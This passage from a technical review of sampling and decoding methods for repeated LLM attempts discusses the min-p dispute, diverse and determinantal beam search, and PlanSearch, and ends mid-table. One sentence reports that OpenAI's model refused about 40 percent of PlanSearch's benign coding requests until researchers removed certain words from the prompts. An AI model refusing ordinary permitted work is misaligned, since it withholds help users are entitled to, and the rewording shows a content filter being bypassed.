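Nguyen and colleagues say the two truncation rules perform similarly below T = 1.5, though min-p was about three points ahead at T = 1. At T = 1.5, accuracy with nucleus sampling collapsed, much as in the toy vocabulary, while min-p kept about half of the accuracy at T = 0. Llama models showed the same pattern. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, min-p with a fraction of 0.05 and nucleus sampling both solved 80.4 percent of problems at T = 1. At T = 1.5, min-p solved 67.3 percent and nucleus sampling 48.4 percent. The results for a fraction of 0.1 are less reliable, because the paper prints the same three scores for two Llama models at temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3,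 so at least one set must be wrong.

The paper also reports results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At T = 3, Mistral 7B scored 24.6 percent with min-p and 0.5 percent with nucleus sampling. Guessing would score 25 percent, so this result mainly shows that the model still produced readable answers under min-p.

These are success rates for single attempts, and min-p at T = 1.5 had roughly half the success rate of T = 0. That loss is worthwhile only if repeated attempts become more useful. Nguyen and colleagues took several attempts per problem, chose the final answer by majority vote and plotted accuracy against diversity for 20 settings of each rule. They measured diversity by the entropy of the correct attempts. They used a language model to convert each correct attempt into a vector, then computed the covariance of the vectors and derived an upper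 bound on the entropy from it. The covariance gives an upper bound because the normal distribution has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance.

In the plot, min-p generally had higher accuracy than nucleus sampling at a given diversity. Its settings also covered a wider range than those for nucleus sampling, which clustered together. The diversity measure reflects only how much correct solutions differ from one another, so the plot does not show whether min-p made any new problems solvable.

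### The dispute over min-p

ICLR, a major machine learning conference, selected the min-p paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then re-examined the paper's evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that min-p does not improve quality, diversity or the balance between them.

Their main experiment repeated the GSM8K test on nine models, each in a base version and a version with further training. They tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings for each truncation rule and three runs of each combination. A rule with more settings has more chances of a high score, so they compared the rules using equal numbers of settings. For each N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings per rule at random, recorded the best score and averaged over 150 repetitions. In a blog post, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that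 the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompts had the wrong format for most models, a second run gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher on two Gemma 2 models.

The equal-tuning test compares each rule's best score across many settings, while the original experiment compares the rules at fixed temperatures. The best setting will usually be at a moderate temperature, where all the rules perform alike, so min-p can lead at T = 1.5 without raising the best attainable score. The revised min-p paper defends comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, but stress that all the rules do meaningfully worse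 there than at ordinary temperatures.

Other results in the min-p paper support the argument about tuning. With a nucleus total of 0.5 and a limit of ten tokens, Mistral 7B solved 38.7 percent of GSM8K problems at T = 1, 30.4 percent at T = 2 and 12.5 percent at T = 3. With a min-p fraction of 0.3, it solved 39.4, 30.8 and 13.3 percent at the same temperatures. Much of min-p's lead in the main comparison therefore seems to come from the settings chosen, since a nucleus total of 0.9 truncates too little at high temperatures. A min-p fraction of 0.7 raised the score at T = 3 to 40.4 percent. However, that setting keeps only tokens whose probability at T = 1 was at least 0.7³, or 34 percent, of the top token's, and few tokens would meet that requirement at most steps.

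The human ratings are weaker evidence than Nguyen and colleagues first claimed. In the first study, participants read three short stories per setting and rated their quality and how different the stories seemed from one another. The paper originally left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of the data. It also pooled all settings into one statistical test, including a nucleus total of 0.1, which keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran twelve separate tests on the settings meant to give high diversity. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5 percent level. After a correction for the number of tests, only one did, which compared min-p with sampling without truncation on quality at T = 3.

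All 54 participants whose ratings counted read the same stories, so adding participants could not average out chance differences in the stories the model produced. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the diversity ratings. The second study replaced the three short texts with one complete story per setting, and ratings of a single story can't measure how much repeated attempts differ. The second study's highest diversity score, 7.80 for min-p at T = 2, is probably a mistake, since Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data.

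A language model also judged stories in pairs. At T = 1, min-p won 52.0 percent of its comparisons against sampling without truncation, and nucleus sampling won 50.1 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these were the higher of two available scores for min-p and the lower of two for nucleus sampling. The revised paper gives 50.4 percent for nucleus sampling, but the margins of error are nearly four points, so which score is used hardly matters. The best min-p result, 56.5 percent at T = 1.5, fell to 52.9 percent with the same settings and a different random seed.

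Nguyen and colleagues responded mainly by revising their paper. They restored the missing ratings, added the second study and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, but still concluded that min-p is better in quality and diversity. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, at common settings, min-p loses accuracy more slowly than nucleus sampling as temperature rises. The re-analysis did not cover the plots of accuracy against diversity, so min-p may still have an advantage there. The critique has not passed peer review. According to *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026), conferences had rejected it several times by April 2026.

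### Comparisons at equal diversity

Two sampling methods can produce different amounts of variety at the same temperature, so comparing them at that temperature doesn't establish which one better balances quality and diversity. Two studies from 2020 instead tried several settings of each method and compared quality at equal diversity.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue 48 short passages by 30 tokens each. They compared nucleus sampling, temperature and top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy, calculated over all possible continuations instead of over the next token. People's ratings, which produced over 38,000 paired comparisons, were similar for all three methods over a wide range of entropy. The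 methods differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling did best and temperature worst.

Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared the same three methods on a smaller GPT-2 model trained on news text. They measured diversity of wording with self-BLEU and n-gram entropy. Self-BLEU is the overlap in short word sequences between each text and the others, and n-gram entropy measures how evenly the texts use such sequences. At equal diversity, the three methods produced text of similar quality, as measured by human ratings and by overlap with real news text.

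Nadeem and colleagues looked for an explanation in the properties the three methods share. Each method lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution, keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, and preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between the log probabilities of the remaining tokens. New methods with all of these properties performed as well as the old ones. A method that forced every step to the same entropy, which flattened the distribution wherever the model was confident, did much worse.

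At each step, min-p keeps only the most likely tokens, so at T = 1 or below it has all three properties and should perform much like the other methods. Above T = 1, temperature raises the entropy instead of lowering it, which can do harm at steps such as the one where "light" was nearly certain. Min-p limits that harm by removing most alternatives at those steps. Both 2020 studies tested only temperatures up to 1, so their results are consistent with the methods differing little at ordinary temperatures and more at high ones.

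### Why the likeliest text is not the best

Truncation can improve quality, but truncating too strictly can make text worse. Zhang and colleagues had people rate GPT-2 continuations with a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with the probability of the text up to a log probability of about −58, then fell. Over 30 tokens, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token. The researchers call this fall the likelihood trap. The most probable texts tended to be repetitive, and one copied the opening of the passage it was meant to continue.

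Fewer than 0.5 percent of ordinary samples were beyond the turning point, so an operator who samples at T = 1 will rarely see such texts. Very low temperatures and strict truncation make them much more common, and repeated attempts may return the same poor text. But the trap depends on the kind of task. In the main GSM8K comparison, which used common nucleus and min-p settings, Mistral 7B did better at T = 0 than at T = 0.7 or above.

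Zhang and colleagues also tried to favour probable texts while avoiding the trap. Their method drew complete texts, discarded those beyond the turning point and accepted each of the rest with a chance that rose with its probability. Apart from the discarded texts, this is equivalent to sampling at a whole-output temperature below 1. People rated the method below every other at comparable entropy. Slocum and colleagues found an advantage for whole-output temperature, but they compared temperatures above 1, so the two results don't conflict. Zhang and colleagues' method may have failed because the turning point varied between passages while the cut-off was fixed. For some passages, the cut-off removed nearly half of the texts and left the worse ones.

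### Newer methods

*Control the Temperature* (2025) describes a method called selective sampling, which is different from Zhang and colleagues' method of the same name. At each position, it chooses between taking the top token and sampling at a high temperature. In the paper's plots of quality against diversity, existing methods, including min-p and nucleus sampling, usually follow the same curve, with none clearly better than the others. Selective sampling improved on min-p only slightly at temperatures up to 0.5 and by more at higher ones.

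The method took the top token more often at high temperatures and on harder tasks, such as the Minerva mathematics problems. Taking the top token is the strictest truncation, since it removes every alternative at that position. The method could therefore improve the average attempt at a hard problem while making some solutions unreachable, and comparing average quality would not reveal the loss.

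P-less sampling, presented as an oral at ICLR 2026, has no truncation setting to tune. It was evaluated mainly by accuracy averaged over temperatures from 0.5 to 2, which favors methods that stay accurate at high temperatures. Schaeffer argues that this evaluation repeats the problems of the min-p comparison. On GSM8K with a Llama 2 model, p-less sampling scored 0.267 on this measure, and nucleus sampling with p set to 0.4 scored 0.264. In Schaeffer's preliminary tests, most of the differences disappeared when the methods were tuned equally.

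*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) measured diversity by the similarity between pairs of responses. With min-p, 81 percent of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and the paper concluded that more varied output would require changes to training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure here is little evidence about what a more effective sampling method could do.

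## Diverse beam search

Diverse beam search modifies beam search, an older method that looks for highly probable texts without random sampling. It builds several attempts in parallel and lowers the scores of tokens that other attempts have already used. Temperature and truncation change the distribution that attempts come from, but the model still draws each attempt separately, so two can be the same.

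Beam search keeps a fixed number B of partial texts, called beams. At each step it extends every beam by every possible token, scores the results by log probability (the sum of the logarithms of their token probabilities), and keeps the best B. With B = 1 it takes the top token each time. A wider beam can find more probable texts. In the earlier example of an answer that begins with A (0.6) or B (0.4), always taking the top token gives an answer with probability 0.24, while two beams find one with probability 0.36.

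Standard beam search usually produces outputs that are near-copies of each other. Suppose a program can begin with a loop (probability 0.6) or a recursive call (0.4). The loop has two equally likely continuations that differ only in a variable name, and the recursive call has four equally likely continuations. After two steps, each loop version has probability 0.30 and each recursive version 0.10, so a search that keeps two candidates keeps both loop versions. It can't recover the recursive approach later, because beam search never returns to a candidate it has dropped.

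### Splitting the beams into groups

Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, wanted to score the beams as a set, but the number of possible sets at one step can easily reach 10^60. They therefore divide the B beams into G equal groups and extend the groups in turn:

1. The first group takes an ordinary beam search step.
2. The second group extends its own beams, with a penalty for any extension that resembles the first group's texts.
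3. Each later group does the same, with penalties for resembling any earlier group.
4. Once every group has added a token, the first group moves on to the next position.

Group g keeps the B/G extended texts y with the highest values of

log P(y) − λ × Σ similarity(y, group h), summed over the earlier groups h = 1, …, g − 1

The diversity weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes a beam for resembling beams in earlier groups. In the simplest version, the Hamming penalty, similarity is the number of beams in earlier groups with the same token at the same position. Vijayakumar and colleagues also tried penalties for repeated word sequences and for words with similar meanings, but the Hamming penalty gave the best captions. They got their best results with one beam per group. With this setting, the first group always takes the top token, so the set includes the answer the model would give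 at T = 0.

### One step by hand

Suppose two groups have one beam each, both beams contain the same text so far, and three tokens can come next. If the first group chooses A, the algorithm subtracts λ from A's score in the second group.

| Token | Probability | Log probability | Second group's score, λ = 0.2 | Second group's score, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.89 | −1.49 |
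| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

At λ = 0.2 the second group also chooses A, and at λ = 0.8 it chooses B. It switches at λ = ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51. At λ = 0.8, the second group chooses another token over the top one only if that token is at least 45 percent as likely.

When grammar leaves little choice, the probabilities might instead be 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The second group then takes the poor token B only if λ exceeds ln(0.98/0.015), or about 4.2. But the penalty on A grows by λ with each earlier group that chose it. If λ is 0.8 and many groups reach this position with the same text, the first six take A. For the seventh, the penalty on A is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, so it takes B. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values of λ from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks and that much higher values produced ungrammatical text.

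### Captions, questions and translations

The original experiments used recurrent neural networks, which were then the standard models for text. The models generated image captions, questions about images, and French translations of English text. Vijayakumar and colleagues scored both the most probable output and the best of 20 outputs. The second score is like pass@20, but graded instead of pass or fail. SPICE measures agreement with captions or questions written by people, and BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. The last column gives the factor by which diverse beam search increased the number of distinct four-word sequences, relative to the length of the text.

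| Task and score | First output, beam search | First output, diverse | Best of 20, beam search | Best of 20, diverse | Increase in distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, SPICE | 16.27 | 16.78 | 27.34 | 28.09 | 2.4× |
| PASCAL-50S captions, SPICE | 4.93 | 5.36 | 8.74 | 9.29 | 2.9× |
| Questions, SPICE | 15.17 | 16.49 | 26.74 | 27.94 | 2.3× |
| Translation, BLEU | 13.52 | 13.69 | 18.44 | 18.77 | 1.7× |

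Diverse beam search roughly doubled or tripled the variety of wording, but it improved the best of 20 outputs by only 2 to 6 percent. The first output did not get worse. On PASCAL-50S, diverse beam search found more probable captions than beam search, with an average log probability of −6.53 against −6.91, presumably because its groups searched more widely. These scores don't measure how much quality the average output lost.

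The benefit depended on how many good answers a task had. When people chose between captions from the two methods, they preferred diverse beam search for 51 percent of simple images, 70 percent of average ones and 84 percent of complex ones.

### Penalising siblings

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) introduced a method that takes less computation to keep one beam's extensions from filling every slot in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*. They rank each beam's extensions by probability and subtract γ times an extension's rank from its score, where γ is the diversity rate. The best extension of each beam loses γ, the second best loses 2γ, and so on.

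Their illustration has two beams, "he" and "it", each of which can continue with "is" or "has". Suppose the log probabilities are −1.0 for "he is", −1.2 for "he has", −1.5 for "it is" and −1.9 for "it has". Ordinary beam search keeps "he is" and "he has". With γ = 1 the scores become −2.0, −3.2, −2.5 and −3.9, so the search keeps "he is" and "it is" instead, as it does for any γ above 0.3. The penalty isn't based on a comparison of the texts, so two beams with different openings can still make the same point.

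The method helped most when a second step, reranking, chose the final output using information that the search had not used. For long replies in film dialogue, the method raised BLEU from 0.89 to 1.06 without reranking and from 1.17 to 1.68 with it. For English–German translation, BLEU stayed at 19.8 without reranking and rose from 21.5 to 22.1 with it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky suggest that translation gained little because the model had few plausible alternatives. A checker that tests every attempt also uses information that the search had not used, so the method should work well for repeated attempts at programming or mathematics, provided that the alternatives include correct ones.

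### Scoring the whole set

Diverse beam search compares each group only with earlier groups, and it can return the same text more than once. *Determinantal Beam Search* (Meister, Forster and Cotterell, 2021) gives an example with five beams and a weight of 0.4, where four of the five translations of one German sentence were "But telling the truth is not a crime."

Their alternative gives a single score to each possible set of beams. At each step it looks for the set Y that maximises

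log det(D + wK), restricted to the rows and columns for Y

D is a diagonal matrix of the candidates' probabilities, K contains their similarities to one another, and w is the diversity weight. For two candidates with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and similarity s, on a scale where each candidate has similarity 1 to itself, the determinant is

(p₁ + w)(p₂ + w) − w²s²

At w = 0 the determinant is p₁p₂, and the method reduces to ordinary beam search. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. At w = 0 the method selects the first two, whose determinant is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the first and third. At w = 0.5 the determinant for the first two is 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.81, or about 0.60, so the method selects the first and third, whose determinant is 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.70. Finding the best set exactly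 is too slow for larger beams, so the algorithm builds the set greedily, one candidate at a time.

Meister and colleagues tested determinantal beam search on translation, measuring similarity by shared word sequences. For sets of 20 translations, they chose each method's most varied setting among those with a median BLEU close to the best. From German to English, the average share of distinct word sequences was 0.19 for determinantal beam search and 0.16 for diverse beam search, with median BLEU scores of 26.2 and 26.5. This advantage is small, and they tuned other settings beforehand only for determinantal beam search.

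### Attempts chosen together

Beam search and these variants don't use random numbers, so the same model, task and settings should give the same set of outputs every time, as at T = 0. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that pass@k assumes independent draws from the model's distribution. Diverse beam search doesn't meet this assumption, because its outputs are not random draws and each depends on the ones before it.

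This can help or hurt. In the earlier step with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the choice of token might decide whether the answer is right. If B is correct, two independent attempts at T = 1 include it with probability 0.51, while two groups with λ = 0.8 always include it. If C is correct, two independent attempts include it with probability 0.36, while the two groups never do. A third group would choose A again, because A with one penalty still scores higher than C, and a fourth would choose C.

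Binomial bounds therefore don't apply to diverse beam search. When twenty independent attempts at a task all fail, an evaluator can reject a success rate of 14 percent or more at the usual 95 percent level, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Twenty failures from a diverse beam search don't justify that conclusion. In the example where C is correct, both groups fail every time the evaluator repeats the search, even though a fifth of ordinary samples would succeed.

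The pass@k estimator from the Codex paper also fails, because it treats every subset of k attempts as equally good evidence. But with one beam per group, the first k groups of a large run match a run with only k groups, so an evaluator can find the result for each k from the first k outputs. The share of benchmark tasks that the set of outputs solves is also a sound score, as long as each task counts as one observation.

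Outputs drawn at random can still depend on one another. Stochastic beam search, which Meister and colleagues used for comparison, samples without replacement, so its outputs are always different texts.

### Different tokens, same solution

All these penalties act on tokens or word sequences, and different tokens can express the same solution. One extra word at the start of a text shifts every later token by one position, so the Hamming penalty may miss an otherwise exact copy. The five translations that determinantal beam search gave of the sentence about telling the truth differed in details such as "isn't" for "is not". In a program, new variable names can avoid a penalty while the same bug remains.

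Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, tested whether variety of meaning is more useful than variety of wording. They drew 100 answers per problem from Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8K and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They then grouped the answers by meaning, using a model that turns text into vectors, and kept the most probable answer from each of 25 groups. This selection contained a correct answer for up to 95 percent of problems, compared with 92 percent when they kept the 25 most probable answers overall. Grouping by shared character sequences also did worse than grouping by meaning.

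Even answers that differ in meaning can have the same outcome. In one of their examples, 22 of the 100 answers were correct, and nine of the ten meaning groups contained at least one correct answer. Most groups contained both correct and incorrect answers.

### Tests on current language models

Few studies have tested diverse beam search on large language models. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing, where it performs poorly. Limited access has also hindered testing. According to *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the interfaces to ChatGPT and GPT-4 offered only temperature and nucleus sampling at the time.

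That study includes programming and mathematics but scored only one final output per task. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B, with each method's settings tuned for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Top token each time | Beam search | Diverse beam search | Temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| MBPP | 17.8 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 16.3 |

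Diverse beam search had no clear advantage over beam search, and both were 1.13 to 1.41 times slower than taking the top token. A majority vote over 20 nucleus samples reached 22.1 percent on GSM8K. Comparing this score with diverse beam search's favours sampling, because the vote used all 20 samples while diverse beam search kept only one of its four or eight beams.

Shi, Cui and colleagues counted a task as solved if any output was correct. With Qwen-2.5-3B, they found that group beam search, their name for this family, was the second-best method on many tasks, behind their own new method, which penalises similar meanings. On Minerva mathematics problems with 25 outputs, the new method solved 86.1 percent and sampling at T = 1.5 solved 71.2 percent. Other researchers mostly found that the best temperatures for mathematics were well below 1.5, so the gap is probably larger than the benefit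 of joint selection.

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) used sets of ten answers to estimate a model's uncertainty about factual questions, and diverse beam search did worse at this than plain beam search. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) applied a related idea to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Making each sample avoid the earlier ones raised pass@16 on HumanEval, sometimes with a slight loss in pass@1, but applying this too strongly lowered performance. None of these studies measured how often at least one output of a diverse beam search solves a programming task, so the method's value for repeated attempts at code remains largely untested.

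## PlanSearch and varying the plan before the solution

Penalising repeated tokens can produce the same solution in different words. In plan-conditioned generation, the model writes a plan and then a solution that follows it, so attempts can differ in approach.

Ordinary sampling often leaves the approach unchanged because most of the random choices made in writing a program don't affect it. Suppose a model first chooses algorithm A with probability 0.98 or algorithm B with probability 0.02, then makes 50 choices, each between two equally likely variable names or line layouts. There are 2^50 possible wordings for each algorithm, so two attempts almost never have the same text, but they use the same algorithm 96 percent of the time. If only B works, about two in a hundred attempts could succeed.

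Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* that even at high temperatures, repeated attempts often changed minor details of the code but kept the same mistaken idea. Their method, PlanSearch, varies the ideas before the model writes any code.

### From observations to programs

PlanSearch sends a series of requests to one model:

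1. Ask for observations about the problem, which serve as hints. The model usually gives three to six.
2. Form every subset of at most two observations, including the empty one.
3. For each subset, ask for new observations that build on it, and form subsets of these in the same way.
4. For each resulting combination, ask for a plan in words. Then have the model suppose that the plan is wrong, criticise it and write another.
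5. Have the model turn each plan into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then into Python.

If every request returns four observations, each of the two levels has 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 subsets, which makes 121 combinations and 242 programs. In the experiments, a run usually produced 300 to 400 programs. Many observations may be false, but a false one spoils only the attempts that build on it.

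Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, IdeaSearch. For each attempt, the model writes one plan, then implements it in a separate call.

### Results with 2024 models

The main comparison used LiveCodeBench competition problems published between May and September 2024. Wang and colleagues chose these dates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in April, could not have seen the problems. All models ran at T = 0.9 with top-p of 0.95, except o1-mini, whose API allowed only T = 1 with no truncation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

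| Model | One plain attempt | 200 plain attempts | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

These are all 2024 models, so the differences between methods are more useful than the scores. For the first four models, PlanSearch raised pass@200 by 12 to 21 percentage points. The gains were smaller on two easier benchmarks, at 1.3 to 9.6 points on HumanEval+ and 4.8 to 10.7 points on MBPP+.

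For those four models, IdeaSearch alone achieved more than half of each LiveCodeBench gain, so writing a plan matters more than combining observations. Part of IdeaSearch's gain may not come from variety. The prompt for plain attempts allowed only a program in reply, so the model could reason in words only when it wrote a plan. However, IdeaSearch did somewhat better than prompting the model for reasoning and code in a single reply.

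The gain almost disappeared for o1-mini, which already reasons at length before answering. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding one kind of search to another brings diminishing returns, and that a benchmark with over 90 percent of its problems solved leaves little room for improvement. The test was also imperfect, because OpenAI's system refused about 40 percent of PlanSearch's requests until the researchers removed certain words from the prompts, and because the researchers left out the pseudocode step.

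PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, most notably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, where it also had its largest gain with more attempts. On that benchmark, it did not significantly outperform plain sampling until about four attempts. With o1-mini, it also trailed plain sampling when there were few attempts. According to Wang and colleagues, spreading attempts over more ideas makes the model less likely to try any particular idea, including its best guess, but more likely to try at least one that is right.

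A developer can recover much of the loss by running each program on the few example tests that come with a problem and discarding those that fail. With this filter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet using PlanSearch solved 77.1 percent of the problems within 20 submissions, about as many as it solved within 200 without the filter.

The programs from one PlanSearch run share observations, so they are not independent draws. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the usual pass@k estimator. The reported pass@200 is the chance that 200 programs picked at random from one run include a correct one, which may differ from the chance that a new run of 200 programs includes a correct one.

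### How far the plan decides success

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-4o-mini to test whether the difficulty of a coding problem lies in finding a plan or in carrying it out. In one, they collected correct programs from 1,000 GPT-4o attempts per problem and had a model describe them in words. GPT-4o-mini then tried the problems using these descriptions as plans. Even a description of about ten tokens raised its success rate significantly, and longer ones raised it further. The model could therefore implement many solutions that it rarely found on its own, although longer descriptions also left it less to work out.

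In the other experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans of its own for each problem and 25 programs for each plan. The researchers excluded problems that the model always or never solved, which left 75 problems and 375 plans. Success rates calculated for each plan were closer to 0 or 100 percent than those calculated for each problem, and for most plans, nearly all the programs passed or nearly all failed.

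Each plan's success rate comes from only 25 programs, so the rates would vary somewhat by chance even if plans hardly mattered. But at a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 10 points, so chance alone would rarely produce rates near 0 or 100 percent. The result applies to problems of medium difficulty for this model. On harder problems, a sound plan might still be difficult to implement.

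### Five plans or a hundred

If the plan largely decides the outcome, attempts that share a plan tend to succeed or fail together, as attempts at the same task do across a benchmark. Suppose 10 percent of plans are sound, a sound plan always succeeds and an unsound one never does. If 100 attempts are split evenly among five independently drawn plans, the probability of solving the task is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If each attempt uses a new independently drawn plan, the probability is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99 percent. Each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in both cases, but 20 attempts on the same plan are no more likely to solve the task than one.

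The advantage depends on how reliably the model can carry out a sound plan:

| Chance that an attempt with a sound plan succeeds | 5 plans, 20 attempts each | 20 plans, 5 attempts each | 100 plans, 1 attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 88% | >99.99% |
| 50% | 41% | 87% | 99% |
| 2% | 16% | 18% | 18% |

In the last row, the model usually fails even with a sound plan, so the number of attempts matters more than the number of plans. The polarised success rates for GPT-4o-mini suggest that the problems it attempted were more like those in the first two rows.

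PlanSearch can improve on plain repeated sampling by making sound but unusual approaches more common. If planning raised the chance of choosing algorithm B in the opening example from 2 to 10 percent, and B always worked, the chance of solving the task in 20 attempts would rise from 33 to 88 percent. PlanSearch can't gain simply by removing a correlation between attempts, because plain repeated sampling already chooses an approach afresh for each one. PlanSearch also works through combinations of observations systematically, which is closer to using each setting once than to drawing a setting at random for each attempt.

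### Counting ideas instead of wordings

A hundred plans help less if most of them express the same idea. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of programs, each with a description of its idea, and decide whether the ideas were the same. The diversity score for a problem is

D = 1 − (pairs with the same idea) / (all pairs)

For large sets, "Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation" compared all 780 pairs among 40 programs. D is the share of pairs in which the two programs use different ideas. If the 40 programs divide evenly between two ideas, D is 0.51. If 39 share an idea and one differs, D is only 0.05, although both sets contain two ideas.

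Across models and methods, a higher average diversity score went with a larger relative gain from pass@1 to pass@200 on the same benchmark. O1-mini, for example, had little diversity and gained little. Some of this correlation could arise without diversity causing the gain, because a model that solves most problems at the first attempt has little left to gain, and its correct programs may well all use the same standard idea.

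*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) measured variety in mathematical reasoning without asking a model to judge pairs of attempts. It converted each attempt's reasoning, excluding the problem statement and final answer, into a vector, then calculated an effective number of distinct attempts from the similarities between vectors. Plain sampling scored 50.4, and attempts guided by concepts from a trained generator scored 73.0. The methods ranked in the same order on this measure as on gains in pass@k.

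### Hot plans and cooler solutions

An operator can also make plans more varied by sampling them at a higher temperature than the solutions. Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, call the plan an intent, which can be a few keywords, a summary or a comment in a program. They argue that raising the temperature of a whole answer mostly changes its phrasing. An intent has few words to rephrase, so changing even one token can change the approach. The operator can still sample the solution at a lower temperature to keep it coherent.

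To see why this could help, suppose a model chooses between algorithms A and B in a 20-token plan, then writes a 500-token program. Only B works. At T = 1, the model chooses B with probability 0.02, and each token has a 0.001 chance of ruining the answer. At T = 1.5, the probability of choosing B rises to 0.07, and suppose the chance of each token ruining the answer rises to 0.01.

| Plan temperature | Program temperature | Success rate |
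|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.04% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.4% |

Using the higher temperature only for the plan nearly triples the success rate, but using it for the whole answer reduces the rate to almost zero.

The measured gains are smaller. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on 182 LiveCodeBench problems from January to May 2025. The model wrote a comment before every one to three lines of code, with one temperature for comments and another for code. PlanSearch instead writes the full plan first. The researchers tuned the temperatures for pass@10 on 110 earlier problems, trying ten settings for each method.

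| Method | Best temperatures | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.52 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 26.4 |
| Comments, then code | 0.73 for comments, 0.60 for code | 16.5 | 27.6 | 30.2 |

With ten attempts, the method solved seven more problems than plain sampling, and with one attempt it solved four fewer. Both differences are small and come from a single test set. The "cold" temperature used for code was lower than the one used for comments, but still higher than the best one for plain sampling. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that code tolerates more randomness when a comment has just specified what each line must do.

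When comments and code used the same temperature, the method did better than plain sampling at five and ten attempts, but not as well as with two temperatures. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, one temperature did as well as two. Comments also improved results on mathematics problems at T = 0, where they led the model to work in smaller steps. Part of the benefit therefore comes from writing intentions down, as IdeaSearch's results also suggest.

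Plans sampled at a high temperature may still differ only in wording. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a baseline that samples plans at T = 1.2 and responses at the default temperature, and notes that all the baseline's variety still comes from sampling the plan's tokens.

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) compares randomly sampling a change of approach with deliberately generating one. Both methods replace one step in a model's reasoning and continue at T = 0. Sampling the new step at T = 1 solved 148 problems that the original T = 0 attempts had failed, while deliberately generating alternative steps solved 170. Some versions of the deliberate method use the reference answer for guidance, which an operator would not have for an unsolved problem.

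### Planning several attempts together

When a model writes several plans in one reply, each can depend on the ones before it. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a planner list four short outlines for solving a mathematics problem, and a reasoning model used each outline in a separate attempt. They used base models as planners because reasoning models tended to settle on one strategy and start solving the problem.

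If a planner could arrange k attempts, each with success rate p, so that no two ever succeed together, the attempts would solve the task with probability kp, up to a maximum of 1. Independent attempts have a lower chance of solving it. For example, suppose exactly one of four approaches works and the model can't tell which. Four independent random choices include the working approach with probability 0.68, but using each approach once always includes it. The success rate per attempt is 0.25 in both cases.

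The table gives their results for Qwen3 reasoning models on the 2024 to 2026 AIME problems. To get 64 attempts, they repeated the four-outline procedure 16 times.

| Model solving the problems | Planner | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
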